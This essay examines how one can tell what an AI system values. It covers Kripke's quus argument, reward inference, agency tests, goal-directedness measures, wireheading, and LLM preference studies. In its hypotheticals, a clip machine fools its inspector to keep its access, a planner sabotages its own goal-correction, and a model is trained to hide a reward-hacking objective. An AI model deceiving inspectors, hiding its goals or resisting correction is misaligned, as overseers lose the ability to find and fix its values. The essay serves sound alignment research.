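In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". He invents a rival function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, so all their past answers fit both functions. They now work out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic asks what fact about them made "plus" mean addition all along, so that 125 is the right answer and 5 is wrong.

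Kripke argues that neither a calculator's program nor its physical behaviour establishes that it adds. The program is a text that someone has to interpret, and the sceptic can interpret its instructions differently. The physical machine can handle only so many digits, so its behaviour fits any number of functions that differ on longer numbers. It can also break down. When a wire melts and the display shows the wrong answer, we call it wrong because the designer intended a different one. If the designer had intended the wire to melt, the same answer could be correct.

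The 32-bit clip counter, which restarts from 0 after 4,294,967,295 clips, has the same ambiguity. We could say that it counts clips but fails on huge totals, or that it always correctly computes the remainder when the total is divided by 4,294,967,296.

The usual reply is that a machine computes whatever function it is disposed to compute, including on inputs it will never receive. This answers the simplest version of the problem, because a calculator that would display 5 for 68 + 57 has different circuits from one that would display 125, and an engineer could find the difference by inspecting the circuits.

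The reply works less well for breakdowns. Suppose a calculator drops the carried digit when it is hot, and shows 115 for 68 + 57. If its dispositions determine its function, it has made no mistake, because showing 115 when hot is one of its dispositions. Counting only its dispositions under normal conditions doesn't solve this, because heat is abnormal only if the calculator is supposed to add, rather than to drop the digit when hot.

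One could also say the machine computes the simplest function that fits. Kripke objected that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is such a fact. The philosopher David Lewis answered that an interpretation's naturalness is part of what makes it correct, as well as a reason to believe it.

The inspector can leave much of this unsettled, because what the machine will do once it can write to U depends on its circuits, whichever function we say they compute. The circuits that run the Now program differ from those that run the Then program. The argument matters more when the inspector wants to call something an error. Suppose the machine overwrites U once, on a hot afternoon. The inspector needs a standard to decide whether this was a fault or the machine doing what it valued, and the designers' purpose is only one possible standard.

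### Separating values from mistakes

Even an inspector who knew what the machine would do in every possible situation would face a similar problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows this for inferring what a person wants from what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both their values and their way of planning. The paper represents the values by a reward function R and the way of planning by a "planner" *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

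Suppose the machine makes clips from white wire but throws red wire away. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit this behaviour. Each cell in the table gives the reward for making a clip, then the reward for discarding the wire. The last column shows what would happen if engineers kept the reward function but replaced the planner with one that always picks the action with the highest reward.

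| Planner | White wire: clip, discard | Red wire: clip, discard | Behaviour with a faultless planner |
|---|:---:|:---:|---|
| Picks the highest reward, but overlooks uses for red wire | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Makes clips from both |
| Picks the highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No change |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Discards white wire and makes clips from red |
| Ignores reward and follows a fixed rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No preference |

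In the top row, the machine values clips and makes a mistake about red wire, which is probably what most people would guess. The next row rewards the machine for whatever it does, the construction that makes any behaviour optimal. The row below it reverses the sign of every reward and reverses the planner, so the changes cancel out. In general, if (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative.

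The differences matter to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper can turn each length of wire into a clip or into scrap, and each result is worth between −1 and 1. If the helper makes a clip when clips are worth −1 and scrap is worth 1, it loses 2 compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if every reward function remains a candidate, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible loss.

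Preferring simple hypotheses, the usual way scientists deal with an excess of them, can hardly distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given the program for the pair we would consider reasonable, a little more code can run the planner on the reward function and output the whole policy. A few more lines turn that policy into the planner "always do this", with a reward of 0 for everything. The shortest program for this second pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the reasonable pair. The same is true of the reasonable pair with both signs reversed, because reversing them also takes only a few lines.

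This assumes a programming language in which such steps are short. In a contrived language, the code for the reasonable pair could be a single digit. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the reasonable pair is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

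People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them will be enough to work out what someone wants. An obvious one is that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out a planner that always picks the worst option. But assuming that people make only random errors is too strong, because we would then mistake their systematic errors for preferences.

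With a machine, one can also look inside. The result is about policies, and the rows in the table predict different outcomes when engineers replace the planner, a difference that observation alone would not reveal. In the original clip machine, the planner and the function are separate pieces of code, so the engineers would know what to replace. This is harder when the parts are mixed together. If the program has a filter that removes plans involving red wire, the inspector has to decide whether the filter belongs to the machine's planning or to its values. It would help to know whether the machine would remove the filter if it discovered that the filter reduces the number of clips it makes.

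The distinction matters especially for a machine that can rewrite itself. Omohundro expected such machines to correct their own irrationalities. A machine that overlooked red wire because of a flaw in its planner would start using the wire after fixing the flaw, but a machine that valued discarding red wire would keep discarding it.

### Changing the world and telling the machine

A direct way to find out what a system is after is to change what its actions lead to, let it know about the change, and see whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

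In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

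This test also shows which things the mouse wants for their own sake. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would aim left to end up on the right. But if the experimenters then gave it cheese at random, wherever it ended up, it would stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. In general, Kenton and colleagues count something as valued for its own sake if, after experimenters cut off all of that thing's further effects, the agent still adapts to changes in how it comes about.

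The same method can distinguish the two robots described earlier, one that jerks its arm to the left by a fixed rule and one that plans to make as many leftward jerks as possible. If an engineer reverses the motor's wiring and both robots can detect the change, only the planning robot will reverse its commands.

The inspector can use this method on the clip machine without giving the machine access to its memory. Suppose the machine has enough wire for 100 clips or 100 staples, its owners want as many clips as possible, and U holds the clip counter. The inspector makes one of three changes for a single day, and the machine believes what it is told. The table shows what the machine would make that day on each reading.

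| Change | Content | Location | Score | Purpose |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| The register will show 50 whatever happens | Clips | Clips | No preference | Clips |
| An engineer will mistakenly put a staple counter in U before the evening count | Clips | Staples | Staples | Clips |
| The owners now want staples, but U will stay as it is | Clips | Clips | Clips | Staples |

Jamming the register separates the score reading from the other three. The announced change to U separates the content and purpose readings from the location and score readings, and the new orders separate the purpose reading from the rest. No two columns are the same, so the three tests together identify the reading.

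The machine's choices in these tests show what it values only if it believes the announcements and has no reason to mislead the inspector. Suppose the machine values its score, knows that the register is jammed for one day only, and expects the inspector to restrict its access to memory permanently if it doesn't make clips. It gives up no score by making clips that day, and doing so may let it write 2,000,000 into the register later. It therefore makes clips and looks like a machine that values them.

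The inspector also has to think of the right things to change. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the list of variables leaves out the thing an agent values, their procedure will label the causes of that thing as valuable instead. An inspector who did not know about the register would find that the machine adapts to every change in how clips are produced, and would conclude that it values clips.

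Another choice is where to draw the agent's boundary. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent on its own by this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the frozen policy generally does not.

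Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to these tests too, because what a machine does after an announcement is part of its policy. The planner "always do this" can include every response to every announcement. Kenton and colleagues exclude this planner by assuming that agents choose whatever maximises their expected utility in each situation, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. The assumption is reasonable for a machine that runs the decision loop correctly, but an inspector who relied on it would misjudge a machine that overlooks red wire.

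### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number instead. They follow Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. For a single choice, their measure compares the predictions of an agent pursuing a utility function *u* with random guessing:

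goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action) − log P_random(action)]

P_β(a) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *a*)

The number β represents how competently the agent pursues *u*. Trying every value of β allows for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting β is log 2. The mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

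A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. Multiplying *u* by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, and they note that one could add a minus sign to the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

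With the clip machine's original four options, a machine that always makes 100 clips scores log 4, or 1.39, for the goal of having many clips, because no other option makes as many. It still scores about 0.69 for the goal of a high number in the register, because it avoids the two options that would put a huge number there. A machine that always writes to the register scores 1.39 for the register goal and 0.69 for the clip goal. Adding the sign makes both 0.69 scores negative, so the content and score readings are easy to tell apart.

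The measure can't distinguish valuing clips from valuing the score while the machine is unable to tamper with the register. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect one thing only through another, it looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing. In ordinary operation, the machine can affect the register only by making clips, so even if it cared only about its score, it would look at least as interested in clips as in the score. MacDermott and colleagues call such instrumental goals "pseudo-terminal" because behaviour alone can't distinguish them from final goals.

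One of their experiments shows how behaviour can suggest too narrow a goal. They computed the best policy for an agent that must reach a goal area on a small grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the policy's score for its actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, and the policy's score for that function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the goal area, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the function the agent was maximising.

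Like Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the measure depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the top score if the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions, as in the any-behaviour construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs is uninformative. They also warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable, and that a goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may fail to do so in another. They think that working out the algorithm a network has learned could in principle avoid both problems, though this research is at an early stage.

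### Training reward and learned goal

Modern AI systems rarely have a cell U to inspect. Most are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted little by little. Designers often write a reward function for the training, but it isn't necessarily the system's utility function, because it can shape a network without being what the network pursues. Natural selection similarly shaped people who want things other than descendants.

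*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains the difference for systems that plan with a learned world model. Such a system has one part that makes plans and another that adjusts what the planning part finds desirable. When an outcome brings more or less reward than the system predicted, the adjusting part changes the desirability of whatever the system was thinking about at the time. The planning part can't look up the reward function, so it can only use the desires it has so far, which refer to things in its world model, such as clips.

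A system of this kind could come to desire the reward signal itself, but it need not. Suppose clips bring a reward of 10, and each time they do, the adjusting part closes half the gap between the desirability of clips and the reward. Desirability rises from 0 to 5, then to 7.5, and after ten rounds it is about 9.99. Suppose the system learns only then that there is a reward signal and that clips cause it. The remaining gap is 0.01, so the idea of the signal can gain almost no desirability. The post's example is someone who learns as a child that sweets are good, and much later learns which brain signals they produce. Knowing about the signals doesn't make them more desirable than the sweets.

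The result would differ if the system formed an idea of the reward signal early on, or if the adjusting part favoured simple features of the system's inputs over abstract ideas such as "paperclip". The post also distinguishes wanting more reward, other things being equal, from wanting only reward. It suggests that almost all people have something like the first desire but not the second. The idealised reward agent is therefore only one possible product of training with rewards.

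In some designs, what an agent values also depends on which part of it one examines. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action with the highest estimate. By their test, the actor values a high estimate and the critic values accurate estimates. Neither values reward for its own sake, but together they steer the world towards states that bring reward.

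If a trained system plans, the argument for goal preservation applies to whatever goal it has learned. The post predicts that, by default, the planning part would try to sabotage the adjusting part once it knew that part existed. The designers could then not correct the goal by correcting the reward.

### The preferences of language models

One can at least ask a language model, a network trained to produce text, what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model with a habit of answering "A" would count as indifferent.

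They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible under this rule:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the better one about 84% of the time.

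Larger models gave more coherent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with about a quarter for random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' answers better. In larger models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

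Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". There is good evidence that utility functions can summarise the models' choices, at least for these questions and for models available by early 2025. The evidence that the models have utilities that produce those choices is weaker.

As part of their case for that claim, they predicted an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, using a linear formula fitted to the same preference data. This shows that the information is present in the network. But a system can contain information without using it, as the floor-sweeping machine did with its clip counter, which no other part of its program read. To show that a network uses such information, one would have to alter that internal activity and see whether the network's choices changed as predicted.

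Coherent answers also don't show whose preferences they express. An actor playing a miser could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still be generous in his own life. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model simulate more than 30 politicians and other political entities, and used the same method to calculate utilities for each of them. One network can therefore produce many sets of preferences, depending on whom it is asked to imitate. The preferences it expresses when nobody assigns it a role may be its own, or may belong to a character it was trained to play by default.

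The method also forces a choice, so a model with no view has to pick something, and if it leans slightly but consistently one way, the method records a preference. Some of the most striking results are sensitive to such leanings. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated such rates by fitting a curve for each country, with the utility of N lives equal to a × ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With *a* equal to 1, a bias in the answers that doubled the difference in *b* from 1.15 to 2.3 would raise the rate from about three to one to ten to one.

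One of Mazeika and colleagues' tests bears directly on self-modification. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked how much it would like each future. Larger models gave more negative answers, especially about reversals of strong preferences. A hedonistic agent, which judges a change by the function it will have afterwards, would have no such objection. The answers fit an agent that judges changes by its present values, as the content reading predicts. But the questions were about imaginary futures, and the researchers say the answers do not show the models actively resisting changes. A network might also answer this way only because it had learned from human writing that people dread losing their values.

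### An audit with a known answer

Nobody can check a conclusion about an ordinary language model's values against the truth. One way to get around this is to give a model a particular goal and see whether investigators can find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "auditing game" of this kind, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025.

One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, a separate network that scores answers during training, usually as a stand-in for human judges. The team also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then tested the model's behaviour, used tools to interpret its internal activity, and analysed its training data.

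The hidden objective resembles the score reading, since the model aimed at whatever the reward model scored highly, including things it scored highly by mistake. Answers that score well usually also please the user, so the objective would be hard to spot in ordinary conversation. Asking the model about it would not help much either, given its training.

Several teams nevertheless found the objective and the biases involved. Their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This is encouraging for investigators inside a company, who can read the training data, but less so for outsiders, who usually can't. The experiment also covered only one model and a handful of teams, and somebody had deliberately trained the objective into the model. A goal that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the data.

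A machine's history affects its behaviour only through its present physical state, but it can be good evidence about that state. If the clip machine had learned its goal, the most useful records would be from times when its score didn't match the number of clips it made, such as a week when the register was stuck on a high number while the machine made nothing. If the training procedure rewarded it for that week, the inspector would have reason to suspect it had learned to value the number. If the score always matched the clips during training, the records would fit both goals equally well, and the inspector would have to jam the register and watch what the machine did.
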